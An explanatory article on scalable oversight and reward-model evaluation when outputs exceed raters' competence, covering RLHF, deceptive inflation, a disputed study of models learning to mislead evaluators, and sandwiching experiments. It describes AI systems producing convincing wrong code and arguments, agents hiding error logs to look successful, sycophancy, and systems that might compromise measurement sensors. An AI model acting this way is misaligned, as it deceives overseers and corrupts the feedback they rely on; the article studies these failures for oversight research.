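# Evaluating reward models on outputs that exceed human evaluators' competence

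## What does it mean for an output to exceed its evaluator's competence?

A reward model is a learned function that takes a request and an AI system's answer and returns a number, with higher numbers for better answers. Developers use reward models to train language models (systems that generate text, including computer code) and to choose among their answers, because paying people to grade every answer would cost too much. Raters, often paid contractors or ordinary users, compare answers, and developers fit the reward model to those comparisons. This assumes that raters can tell a better answer from a worse one. They mostly can for a polite email, but they may not be able to for a 3,000-line program, a proof in an unfamiliar branch of mathematics or a research report. When they can't, developers cannot tell from the ratings alone whether the reward model has captured what they intend.

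Researchers usually treat this problem as part of "scalable oversight". In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman, Hyun and colleagues define that as the ability to provide reliable supervision, through labels, reward signals or critiques, that keeps working once models reach broadly human-level performance. They credit the idea to a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues.

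### From comparisons to a score

Training starts with pairs. A rater sees a request and two answers, A and B, and picks the better one. To turn many such picks into scores, developers commonly use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores that the reward model gives the two answers. Then

$$P(\text{rater prefers A to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

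The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score difference. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two gives about 88%. Adding ten to every score doesn't change these probabilities, so a score of 7 has no meaning by itself. Training adjusts the reward model to maximize the probability that the formula assigns to the raters' actual choices.

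This procedure does not take correctness into account. If seven raters in ten prefer a fluent wrong answer to a clumsy right one, the best-fitting scores put the wrong answer ahead by ln(7/3), or about 0.85. Adding a thousand more raters of the same kind would only make this estimate more precise.

Developers then use the scores in one of two ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In best-of-n selection, the unchanged language model produces n answers to one request (sixteen, for example), and the user gets the one with the highest score. Both methods favour high-scoring answers regardless of why they scored high, so the most harmful mistakes are bad answers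 that the reward model scores too high.

### Three quantities that share the name "reward"

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish three easily confused scores. The true reward, written R*, is the score an output would get if someone judged it correctly by the intended standard. The human rating is the score an actual person gives it, usually working alone and under time pressure. The learned score is an automatic imitation of that rating, and is the only one of the three that RLHF directly optimises.

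Their programming experiment gives each quantity a concrete form. R* was 1 if a program passed all of the benchmark's unit tests for it, an average of 34, and 0 otherwise. A unit test runs the program on one input and compares the result with the right one. The human ratings came from ten students of computer science or electronic engineering, who had ten minutes per program. The researchers didn't have enough human judgements to train a reward model for the learned score, so they ran a pilot to see how the raters worked and built a stand-in. The raters wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program, all simple, so the stand-in gave a program 1 if it passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark.

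This crude rule had a correlation of 0.59 with the human ratings, only slightly below the raters' correlation with one another, which was 0.63. R* had a correlation of 0.49 with the ratings, so passing two easy tests predicted the raters' verdicts better than being correct did.

So there are two gaps. The first, between the learned score and the human rating, tends to shrink with more comparisons and bigger reward models. The usual test of a reward model, how often it agrees with people, measures this gap. The second, between the human rating and R*, comes from the raters, so collecting more ratings from the same people under the same conditions doesn't reduce it.

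Wen and colleagues describe R* as what developers truly want, and add that in practice it typically comes from experts without a time limit, often several of them together. These two descriptions nearly coincide for an exercise with 34 good tests, but they diverge when an output is too hard for every available expert. A proof, for example, is still valid or invalid even if no available expert can tell which. Using R* also means assuming that a right score exists, which is fair for code but shakier for contested moral questions. One later reviewer raised this worry about Ajeya Cotra's essay *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), writing that people hardly disagree about the standards for medical advice, but that building AI that does good things in general would run into harder disputes.

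### Why judging is usually the easier job

People often judge work that they could not have produced. Most people would need a while to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051, but anyone given 83 and 97 can check the answer in under a minute. A person who cannot program can still see that an app crashes. Cotra argues more generally that recognising a good outcome is usually easier than generating good behaviour, especially after some time has passed. For example, a year's hindsight shows which stocks rose, however hard it was to pick them.

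RLHF lives off this margin, and the margin is not always there. Take a request for the shortest round trip through thirty cities. Checking that a proposed route visits every city and comes to less than 4,000 kilometres is simple addition. Checking that no shorter route exists is a different job. There are about 4.4 × 10³⁰ possible round trips, and a judge who has only the route to go on must in effect solve the problem again. (Good algorithms avoid listing every trip, but the judge has to run one of them too.)

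One successful case can show that something works at least sometimes, but it can't show that nothing is wrong with it, because that claim covers every case. Much of what developers want from advanced code and research is a claim of this broader kind. They want code with no security holes and no input that breaks it, and reports that don't leave out a better explanation of the data. A rater who approves an output after two or three easy tests is treating it as free of such flaws when the tests have shown only that it works in some cases.

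### The evaluator's horizon

The evaluator's horizon separates the outputs an evaluator can judge reliably, with a given amount of time and set of tools, from those they can't. Changing the evaluator, the time or the tools moves the horizon.

Whether an output exceeds an evaluator's competence depends heavily on the individual, even among people the same firm recruited for the same job. Bowman and colleagues had five people answer questions from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions that run up to professional level, and five others answer questions about short stories. Without AI help, one person in the first group got 84% right, while the other four got 57%. In the second group, one person got 89% and the other four got 49%. The researchers excluded both high scorers from their results because the experiment needed people who lacked something the AI system could supply.

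The short-story task shows that a time limit alone can put questions beyond evaluators' competence. The questions suit any college-educated adult fluent in English who has read the story, but participants had only five minutes for each story of about 5,000 words, which ordinarily takes 15 to 30 minutes to read.

Tools can extend what an evaluator is competent to judge. The student programmers in the 2024 experiment could run the code and try their own inputs. Without that, they would have had to trace each program by eye. A proof checker or an AI assistant can help in the same way.

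The boundary of an evaluator's competence is blurry. The four weaker readers scored 49% on questions with four options, well above the 25% expected from guessing, but nobody would call them reliable. Someone has to decide how much error reliable judgement allows, and that should depend on how much harm a mistake would do.

Specifying the evaluator also resolves an apparent disagreement about whether AI systems have passed the horizon. The essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* held that they had not at the time of writing, because people could still understand what models were doing by reviewing it directly, with some help from other models when transcripts were long. Yet Wen and colleagues found that raters often misjudged the outputs of models that were small even then. Both can be right, because the essay is about whether a person can check a transcript at all, while the experiment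 tested what a person can check in three or ten minutes. Ratings for training usually come from people working under similar time limits.

### Four ways to be past it

The most ordinary way for an output to exceed its evaluator's competence is for the evaluator to run out of time. A reviewer with ten minutes for a 3,000-line program has a fifth of a second per line. Even on much smaller algorithmic exercises, students with ten minutes per program gave the wrong verdict 31.3% of the time. Another group had three minutes to choose between two answers about a long passage and erred in 41 to 43% of cases, where random guessing would give 50%. These figures are for models before RLHF, and raters did worse after it. Giving evaluators more time would solve this problem, but it is expensive.

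More time does little to help a rater who lacks the relevant knowledge. Suppose a proof replaces "the limit of these areas" with "the area under the limit". This step is legitimate in many proofs, but it fails for the sequence of functions in which the nth has height n between 0 and 1/n and is zero everywhere else. Each function has an area of 1, so the limit of the areas is 1. But at any fixed point the values eventually drop to zero and stay there, so the limit is zero everywhere and the area under it is 0. A rater who never studied analysis has no reason to question the step, even after another hour with the proof, because they don't know that it is valid only under certain conditions, or what those conditions are. In a research-level proof, very few people may know the corresponding conditions.

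An evaluator with enough time and training can still misjudge an output because they lack a crucial fact. For example, an AI agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps, might be told to run an experiment ten times and report the average, but instead run it thirty times and average the ten best results. If the report is well written and its arithmetic is correct, even a leading specialist could miss this, while a complete log of the runs would reveal it in minutes. Access to records solves this problem as long as the records can be trusted. Cotra expects that to end at some point, because much more capable systems could compromise the cameras and sensors that people use to measure outcomes. It would then become too hard even to tell whether an outcome was acceptable.

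The last way an output can exceed its evaluator's competence is that the evaluator doesn't know which question to ask. The standard illustration is *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario*, an AI Alignment Forum post by johnswentworth. Someone asks a future language model for a cheap, simple fusion generator that a person could build in a garage. The design works as promised, and the user puts the plans online, but never thinks to ask whether the design can easily be turned into a bomb. It can, and the model would have answered truthfully if asked. Anyone can now use the plans to build a thermonuclear warhead at home, and it is too late to withdraw them.

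This case is worse for a reward model than the others. A rater who is short of time or out of their depth often knows it, and can say so if the form allows. Wen's raters could mark their confidence at 50%, though the pay scheme discouraged it. The fusion rater, given two working designs, confidently picks the slightly cheaper one without noticing that it is easy to weaponise, and nothing in the training data distinguishes that choice from any other confident preference. If the other raters have the same blind spot, checking for disagreement among them will not reveal the mistake either.

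Readers of *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario* disagreed about what it illustrates. One replied that it is about misuse, since the spread of dangerous technology could lead to disaster even with a perfectly aligned model, and that the remedy is to control who gets access. Another pointed out that no tool is inherently safe and that people have steadily become better at avoiding accidents. johnswentworth answered with a story about an aircraft that had identical levers for the flaps and the landing gear, placed side by side. Pilots kept retracting the gear as they came in to land, until someone attached a small rubber wheel to the gear lever. On this view, the design was at fault, and a system that is safe only when its user asks the right question has the same fault.

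Who is to blame matters little for evaluation. The user did not want people building warheads in garages, so R* was low even though the rating was high. A better objection is that a nuclear weapons engineer would have asked about bombs straight away, so the scenario as told is partly a case of choosing the wrong rater. But this objection does not apply to a design so new that no specialist yet knows how it can go wrong.

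## Why does agreement with human raters stop being evidence?

Developers usually test a reward model on comparisons they kept out of its training. For each pair of answers, they check whether the model gives the higher score to the one the rater picked, and they report the percentage of matches as its accuracy. Random guessing would get about 50%. As long as raters pick the better answer, this percentage is a fair estimate of how often the reward model does too. When the answers are beyond the raters' competence, the worse of two reward models can get the higher accuracy.

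### A thousand pairs

Suppose a test set has 1,000 pairs of answers. Raters can judge 800 of the pairs and pick the better answer in 95% of them, or 760. The other 200 are too hard for them, and fluent mistakes mislead them so often that they pick the better answer in only 40%, or 80. The labels are therefore right for 840 pairs and wrong for 160.

Suppose we test two reward models on this set. One predicts every choice the raters make, including their mistakes. The other always prefers the better answer.

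| Reward model | Agrees with raters | Prefers the better answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rater-imitating | 100% | 84% |
| Always right | 84% | 100% |

A developer who goes by the test keeps the rater-imitating model and discards the one that is never wrong.

Agreement still carries some information. If a is the share of pairs on which a reward model agrees with the raters, and q is the share on which the raters are right, then the reward model's true accuracy must lie between a + q − 1 and 1 − |a − q|. With q at 84%, a reward model that agrees with the raters on 84% of pairs could be right on 68% to 100% of them. One that agrees on 90% is right on 74% to 94%, and one that agrees on 100% is right on exactly 84%. More agreement therefore keeps raising the worst case, but beyond 84% each added point also lowers the best case by a point. Developers who don't know q for their hard pairs can't tell when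 agreement has passed that threshold.

### Errors that average out and errors that don't

Wrong labels alone do not cause this reversal. Suppose raters pick the better answer 60% of the time on each hard pair, and their mistakes on both hard and easy pairs are random, so nothing about the answers predicts them. The better answer is then always the best guess at what the next rater will pick. A reward model that is always right would match about 880 of the 1,000 labels (760 on easy pairs and 120 on hard ones), and no other model would be expected to match more.

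Adding raters also reduces random error. If 101 raters vote independently on a pair and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. With systematic error, adding raters makes the majority less accurate. If a pair misleads each rater 60% of the time, the majority of 101 is wrong about 98% of the time, and the extra votes make the wrong label look more reliable. A reward model can learn such errors because they correlate with some feature of the answers, such as length or a confident tone. Rater accuracy well below 50% on a large set of two-way choices is a sign of systematic error, since raters who guessed would get about half right.

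Wen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, flattering or long. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises work by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, who analysed preference data from the AI company Anthropic and found that raters tended to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. Training against reward models sometimes produced answers that agreed more with the user but were less truthful. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after the model had become too flattering to be reliable.

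### Where benchmark labels come from

Whether a benchmark has this problem depends on who or what decided which answer was better. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations, which draws on two sources. One is a set of 16,038 votes by 6,120 people on Chatbot Arena, a website where users send a request to two anonymous models and pick the reply they prefer. These labels depend on what the voters noticed or missed.

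For the other source, Frick and colleagues took questions from five existing tests with automatic checks, covering general knowledge, mathematics, science, code and instruction-following. A language model answered each question 32 times, a checker marked each answer right or wrong, and they tested whether reward models scored the right answers above the wrong ones. The best reward model they compared did so on 69% of pairs on average, and on only 59% for the science questions. They assume that expert humans would always prefer a correct answer to an incorrect one. That is reasonable for multiple-choice questions, but a checker that uses only the final answer cannot distinguish good reasoning from a lucky guess. Partly for this reason, they dropped most questions that the language model rarely got right.

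In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) use a different source of labels for almost every kind of task. The benchmark has 1,865 requests, most with one acceptable answer among four, so guessing on those is right 25% of the time. Short programs check whether an answer obeys a precise instruction, such as avoiding a certain letter. For mathematics, they took a majority vote among models' answers, then checked every item by hand. For safety, they had GPT-4o apply written rubrics and checked every example by hand. They produced off-topic answers by altering the request, so the label follows from how they made the answer. For questions with several equally good answers, they wrote and checked the examples themselves with AI help. For factual accuracy, two language models judged each answer independently, and the researchers kept the label only if both agreed, with spot checks.

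The top reward model averaged 84.1%, but got only 66.3% on precise instructions. The benchmark's labels are probably much better than a hurried rater's, but the researchers get them by using only questions that a person or program can already settle. The mathematics runs from school to college level. A proof that no available person can check can't be labelled, so a high score on such a benchmark shows only how well the reward model performs on outputs that the labellers can assess.

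Agreement between two AI judges can mislead for the same reason that agreement among raters can. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, asked several language models whether summaries were faithful to their source articles. The models matched the human labels on 70 to 74% of summaries. Two of them, both built to reason at length, agreed with each other on 89%, whereas human raters agreed on 73%. Both models therefore gave the same answer, contrary to the human label, on between 20 and 25% of summaries. Independent errors would have produced this on 7 to 9%. The human labels may be wrong in some of these cases, but the models' answers overlap far too much to count as two independent opinions.

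### What optimisation does with the remaining errors

A reward model that is wrong on only a few pairs can still cause problems, because training and best-of-n selection favor the highest-scoring answers and so find the ones it overrates.

Suppose a language model answers a hard question correctly 30% of the time, makes a plain mistake 65% of the time and makes a convincing mistake 5% of the time. Raters, and therefore the reward model, score convincing mistakes slightly above correct answers, and both above plain mistakes. Given one right and one wrong answer at random, this reward model scores the right one higher 93% of the time, which looks excellent in a test. The same reward model is then used to choose the best of n answers.

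| Answers to choose from | Chosen answer is correct | Chosen answer is a convincing mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 5% |
| 4 | 64% | 19% |
| 16 | 44% | 56% |
| 64 | 4% | 96% |

Picking the output that the reward model scores highest from a small batch helps, because it removes plain mistakes. As the batch grows, this selection starts to do harm, because a larger batch almost always contains a convincing mistake and the reward model always picks it. The raters would still report improvement with each increase in batch size. Reinforcement learning has a similar effect, though the usual penalty for moving away from the original model limits it.

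Frick and colleagues saw this kind of decline on a benchmark of short programs. As they let reward models choose from more answers, up to 32, many of the models began to choose worse ones.

### A human study of the effect

When chosen answers get worse by the true standard, people may still notice the decline. Wen and colleagues tested whether training against an imperfect reward also misleads the people judging the results. They used the programming exercises, which come from the APPS benchmark, and QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages. They reduced each QuALITY question to two options, the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and had the language model choose one and argue for it. For each task, they sampled 250 questions and had evaluators judge the model's outputs from before and after RLHF, without telling them which was which.

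Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the passage answers in three minutes each, and the ten student programmers judged the programs. Nobody saw the same question twice, and judges earned more money for correct verdicts.

The researchers trained with three rewards. For the passages, they fitted a task-specific reward model to earlier human judgements of arguments about such questions, and a general reward model to votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they used the two-test stand-in.

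| Training reward | Change in human approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted. Wen and colleagues computed it only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions the model got wrong could not have produced the rise. After training with the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong on 58.5% of passage questions, which is worse than random guessing.

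The programmers spent slightly longer on programs the model wrote after training (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so carelessness doesn't explain the change. The error rate rose for 71%, 76% and 90% of evaluators in the three set-ups, which means a few gullible people don't account for the higher averages.

Changes in the outputs are a better explanation. Before RLHF, a wrong program typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. Afterwards, wrong programs could pass all three to five of an evaluator's tests, even though those tests were not used in training. In one case, evaluators caught a pre-RLHF program that passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but accepted its post-RLHF successor, which passed 26.8%. The later programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied more on their own simple tests. When defending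 a wrong answer about the passages, the trained model invented more plausible evidence and contradicted itself less often.

The researchers also trained models directly on R*, the true reward, and had evaluators judge answers to 160 of the questions. Correctness went up, and the evaluators' false positive rate rose much less than under the imperfect rewards. Since the training procedure was the same, this suggests that flaws in the imperfect rewards caused the larger rise.

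The models had about seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and were weak by current standards. The evaluators worked under tight time limits and gave only a right-or-wrong verdict and a confidence level. The study did not test whether more expert evaluators, or the same evaluators with much more time, would have been misled as often.

### A failed replication

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) raised a more serious challenge in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* While trying to build on the passage experiment, they noticed that their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. They found that in the original code the reward model never received the passage, so it could not check an answer against it. The language model received only the opening of the passage, which GPT-4o judged too little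 to settle the question in 86 to 88% of cases. Training could therefore teach the language model little except how to sound right.

Chandna and colleagues reran the general-reward version with whole passages for both models. They also used a newer language model that could read texts of that length, and asked it to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it had slipped from about 52% to 50%. When they cut the passages again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. So part of the original effect may also have depended on the older model or the wording of its instructions. The original researchers replied that they had left out information deliberately, because real raters with little time can't check long documents either.

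That defence has some merit here, since a reward model that isn't given the passage is an extreme version of a rater who has no time to read it. But accepting it means dropping the claim that the effect arises from ordinary, innocuous training, which was the study's main appeal. The passage results are best read as showing what happens when the reward can hardly track correctness. They are little evidence of how often this happens in commercial training.

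The programming result is less affected. Its reward was deliberately crude and did track correctness to some degree. Chandna and colleagues found that the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which could have encouraged dense code. They did not rerun that experiment or repeat the human evaluation for either task. They also accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has already happened in commercial systems that developers tuned on user feedback.

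*Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides further evidence by comparing models before and after RLHF. The share of answers with the top satisfaction rating rose by 48%, to more than 80%. In a set of shopping conversations, all four kinds of misleading language that the researchers counted also increased: empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering (using true statements to create a false impression). Satisfaction and misleading language can therefore rise together without the coding problems in the passage experiment.

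### Raters who see only part of what happened

Theory shows more precisely why the failure occurs. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse a rater who judges an AI agent's work from a log. Write G(s) for the true value of a run s, which plays the part of R*, and O(s) for the log it leaves. The rater forms a belief B(s′ | O(s)), the probability that the run was really s′ given this log, and prefers the run with the higher expected value. Standard RLHF then learns

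$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s))\, G(s')$$

This is the value the run appears to have. More comparisons give a better estimate of G_obs and bring it no closer to G.

In one published example, an agent has to install software, and the log shows either a success message or an error. The agent can also redirect error messages, which leaves the log empty after a failure, just as if the agent had never tried. Suppose, for illustration, that success is worth 10, not trying 0, a visible failure −2 and a hidden failure −6, and that half of all attempts succeed. An attempt is then worth 4 on average with errors visible and 2 with errors hidden. But a rater who thinks an empty log means a hidden failure only 10% of the time values an empty log at −0.6. Hiding errors then appears to be worth 4.7, so RLHF teaches the agent to do it. The rater will prefer visible errors only if they think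 an empty log means a hidden failure more than a third of the time.

Raters can also be too suspicious. In a companion example, the log shows no message whether the agent installs something successfully or skips the installation. A very suspicious rater pushes the agent to print a long log that nobody wants, just to prove that it did the work. Lang and colleagues call this fault overjustification and the earlier one deceptive inflation. They prove that at least one must occur if the log is fully determined by what happened, and if one way of acting is best by G_obs but not by G while another is best by G but not by G_obs. Deceptive inflation means that raters overestimate the behaviour RLHF favours more than they overestimate the truly best behaviour, and that it looks better to them. Overjustification means that the favoured behaviour sacrifices real value so that raters underestimate it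 less.

An obvious remedy is to tell the learning algorithm what raters can see and believe. This helps, but not always enough. After a message of success, the rater can't tell whether the agent had switched off error reporting. If they think both equally likely, their choices reveal only the average value of the two cases. Values of 10 and 10 fit those choices, and so do 0 for success with errors visible and 20 for success with errors hidden. Training on the latter values would teach the agent to hide errors. In general, the feedback fits every function of the form

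$$\tilde{G} = G + G' + c$$

where c is a constant and G′ is any change that some reward could produce and that cancels out in every expectation the rater forms. If such changes exist beyond G′ = 0, even unlimited comparisons and perfect knowledge of the rater's beliefs won't single out G. A test on held-out pairs can't do it either, because all these candidates predict the rater's choices equally well.

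The researchers tested the remedy in four toy cases with a simulated rater. Ordinary RLHF found the best behaviour in none of them. The version that accounted for the rater's limited view found it in three, though the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck. Real raters' beliefs would be much harder to specify than a simulated rater's.

A fuller log would fix the installation example, but it wouldn't help a rater who lacks the knowledge to judge a proof. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) extends the theory to this case. In its model, an output's value is a weighted sum of its features, and the rater can be wrong about how far each feature is present. If validity is worth 10 and clarity 2, a clear but flawed proof is worth 2 and a clumsy but valid one is worth 10. A rater who uses these same weights, but believes the clear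 proof is valid and gives the clumsy one even odds, scores them 12 and 5 and so prefers the flawed proof.

If developers knew what the rater believed about each proof, and those beliefs varied enough to separate the effects of different features, they could infer the weights from the ratings. They would then know that the rater cares mostly about validity. They would still need a way to establish which proofs are valid, and they don't have a full list of the features that raters care about. Lang and Forré suggest using large pretrained models to help fill these gaps, but leave the experiments to later work.

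## What do sandwiching experiments test, and what have they found?

To test whether a method helps people judge outputs beyond their competence, researchers need someone who can tell when those people are wrong. In a sandwiching experiment, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in a 2021 essay, researchers choose a task that specialists can judge and give it to people who can't. The specialists check the results only at the end. The name refers to the model's ability at the task, which falls between that of the two groups.

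Cotra started from the gap between what a model can do and what it does when asked. She suspected that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could give better health advice than strangers on Reddit because it had been trained on a vast amount of text about symptoms and remedies. In practice, it often continued a medical question the way a random internet user might. She wanted to know how people with less medical knowledge than the model contains could get its best advice, and how they could tell that they had.

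She limited the proposal to "fuzzy" tasks, where nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. The Go program AlphaGo Zero probably makes moves that top players could not reliably recognise as good, but its developers didn't need people to judge the moves because the result of the game provides a precise training signal.

### Keeping the experts out

Cotra gave three examples. For coding, researchers would first train a model to write short functions using demonstrations and feedback from expert software engineers, then try to match the result with help only from people who can't program. For specialist questions, experts in economics or physics would set the standard, and people who know very little about the subject would try to reach it. For translation between English and French, people fluent in both languages would set the standard, and the people trying to match it would be fluent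 in only one, perhaps with a dictionary for the other.

The non-experts could use AI systems to explain technical terms or summarise papers, and could split a hard problem among many people. But the procedure must not depend on the researchers' knowledge of the subject, or it would fail in subjects they don't know. Sandwiching deliberately makes the job harder than necessary, since a company that only wanted a good translation model would hire bilingual raters.

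Bowman and colleagues turned the proposal into a procedure involving non-experts, a model, and experts. The non-experts understand what is wanted but lack some crucial skill or knowledge. The model has most of what the task requires but doesn't reliably use it. The experts can judge the work properly and will do so in good faith. Researchers consider the model capable of the task if a modest intervention, such as some further training on good examples, makes it perform well. They call it misaligned if it is capable but does badly when simply asked to do the task.

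The procedure has an inner loop and an outer loop. In the inner loop, the non-experts try to get the model to do the task well by questioning it, rewording their requests or training it further. They are not allowed to consult the experts or anything the experts have written. They stop when they are convinced that the model does the task well enough. The experts then examine the model's work and compare it with the work of a model trained under their own careful supervision. In the outer loop, the researchers revise the technique and run the inner loop again. Finally, they judge whether any technique of that kind is good enough and, if not, how often it fails and how much harm the failures could do.

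The goal is a technique that works on the first attempt, before any expert has commented. When no expert can judge an output, there is no outer loop, so the non-experts must be right when they decide to stop. Picking the best of several attempts also makes a technique look better than it is. Suppose researchers try ten techniques that each produce correct labels 70% of the time, and test each on a different set of 100 questions. The best of the ten would score about 77% on average, purely by luck. Anyone who picked that technique and reported its score would be relying on expert feedback, which won't be available for outputs that no expert can judge.

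### The first human experiment

Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version with the MMLU exam questions and the QuALITY short stories. Participants talked to a 52-billion-parameter assistant that Anthropic had trained to be helpful in conversation. The analysis excluded the two high scorers, leaving four people per task, who answered 100 questions with the assistant and a different 100 without it. They did the assisted questions first, so any benefit from practice would have made the assistant look less useful.

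| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| People alone, weighted vote | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Assistant, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Assistant, best method tried | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with assistant | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with assistant, weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the assistant scored about ten points higher than the assistant's best result and 18 to 28 points higher than people working alone. This closed 55% of the gap between unaided people and experts on MMLU and 63% on QuALITY. The expert figure for MMLU is uncertain, though, because it is an untested estimate of how a committee of specialists would score.

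Participants learned to trust the assistant on facts and to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. On MMLU, they often asked whether each option was true or false in a separate conversation, so that earlier answers couldn't influence later ones. On QuALITY, they asked for a quotation from the story and then looked for it in the text.

The two tasks also differed in how well people knew when they were right. Bowman and colleagues measured the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. With the assistant, this gap fell from 17 to 7 points on QuALITY, where people could check a claim against the story, but rose from 6 to 12 points on MMLU, where they often had nothing to check it against.

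The most confident answers were wrong far too often. On MMLU, the weighted vote reached its maximum confidence of 99% on 84 questions, but only 81% of those answers were right. That is about 16 mistakes, when 99% confidence would imply about one. On QuALITY, 88% of 89 such answers were right, or about 11 mistakes. The voting rule partly explains this. It multiplies the probabilities that the four people give each option, then rescales the results to add up to 100%, so if each person is 60% sure of the same answer, the group becomes about 99% sure. This would make sense if the four opinions were independent, but all four people had consulted the same assistant.

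The experiment was easier than full sandwiching in several ways. Participants could only talk to the model and could not retrain it. An existing answer key replaced the experts, which limited the experiment to multiple-choice questions. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question. They don't seem to have learned much from this, as their accuracy rose by only 0.7 points on average between the first and second halves. But seeing the answers spared them the hardest part of the protocol, deciding without an answer key whether a method is reliable enough to use.

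### Judging the assistant or copying it

A person working with an AI system can score higher than either would alone, even if the person never evaluates the system's answers. Suppose that each MMLU participant either knew an answer or guessed among the four options. To score 57.2% alone, they would have to know about 43% of the answers. If they copied the assistant's answers to the remaining questions, and 57.2% of those were right, they would score about 76%, close to the 75.4% they actually scored with the assistant. The same calculation for QuALITY gives 72%, nearly five points below the actual result, so participants may have added some judgement there. The assistant probably did worse on the questions that people found hard, in which case both estimates of what copying would achieve are too high.

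Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, found signs of this strategy when they reanalysed the conversations from the 2022 experiment. On MMLU, participants sent more messages when they ended up with a wrong answer (5.6 on average) than with a right one (4.5). A second set of data showed a larger difference, 5.8 against 3.6, but QuALITY showed no such pattern. The MMLU result weakens the idea that careful questioning produced the gains on that test, but it doesn't prove that people were copying, because harder questions would lead to both more messages and more mistakes.

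They then recruited 192 people online for a test on subjects the participants were expected to know little about. Each person answered four questions with two options, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban (an invented language). Participants knew that the assistant was usually but not always right. The researchers had chosen the questions so that its direct answer was right on exactly three of the four. People were right 55% of the time alone and 71% of the time after talking to the assistant. They would have scored 75% if they had copied its direct answer every time.

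Overall accuracy doesn't show how people do when the assistant is wrong, which matters most for oversight. Each of the 192 participants had one such question, and 72 (38%) ended up with the right answer. Guessing at random would have given about 50%. In 20 of the 72 cases, the assistant had given the right answer during the conversation. In 40, participants caught it contradicting itself or worked out the answer by combining its replies. So some people evaluated the assistant successfully, but Recchia and colleagues point out that looking for contradictions would fail against a system whose errors were consistent with one another.

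A second study gave people more time and outside sources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered up to 48 questions on similar subjects. For each question, they stated their initial view, read an answer with reasons from GPT-4, and researched the question online for about 20 minutes. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. Freelancers who also got a list of points to check, written by GPT-4, scored 73%, and those without the list scored 74%. Ten other people who had only web search also averaged 73%, and two of them did better than all 106 freelancers.

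Online research made the freelancers more confident in GPT-4's answer even when that answer was wrong. The same happened in a second wave of the study, which offered $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes. People who expect an answer to be right may become surer of it when they confirm any one of its claims, even if the mistake is elsewhere. The research still had some value, because participants moved less towards wrong answers than towards right ones. The study had no randomised group that did the research before seeing GPT-4's answer, so it can't show how much of the misplaced confidence came from seeing the answer first.

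This bias harms a reward model more than its effect on average accuracy suggests. If people tend to accept an assistant's mistakes, their labels contain a systematic error, and a reward model trained on those labels could learn nothing about where the assistant goes wrong, even if three-quarters of the labels are right.

### Weak models in place of people

Sandwiching experiments with human participants usually take weeks to set up, and each question can take a participant tens of minutes. Artificial sandwiching replaces the non-expert with a weaker language model, which can cut the time for testing a new idea to hours. For example, researchers might have a model that can read only short texts question a stronger one about a long document, after warning it that the stronger model isn't always trustworthy.

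The drawback is that two models from the same developer may differ only in ability. The weaker model then does best by always copying the stronger one, and the experiment doesn't test whether an oversight method can handle conflicting aims. Researchers can create a conflict by instructing the stronger model to argue for a wrong answer, but this covers only one kind of misbehaviour. Weak models also make different mistakes from people, so a method that works with them still has to be tested with people.

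Another approach is to program the overseer's flaws directly. Researchers did this with a simplified version of the word game Codenames. The player being trained, a small language model, sees six good words and four bad ones and gives a one-word clue. A fixed program then guesses words in order of their similarity to the clue and stops when it guesses a bad one. The true reward is the number of good words guessed, which can be computed exactly. The overseer is also a program, but it may skip checking some of the good words, ignore some of the bad ones, or measure word similarity inaccurately.

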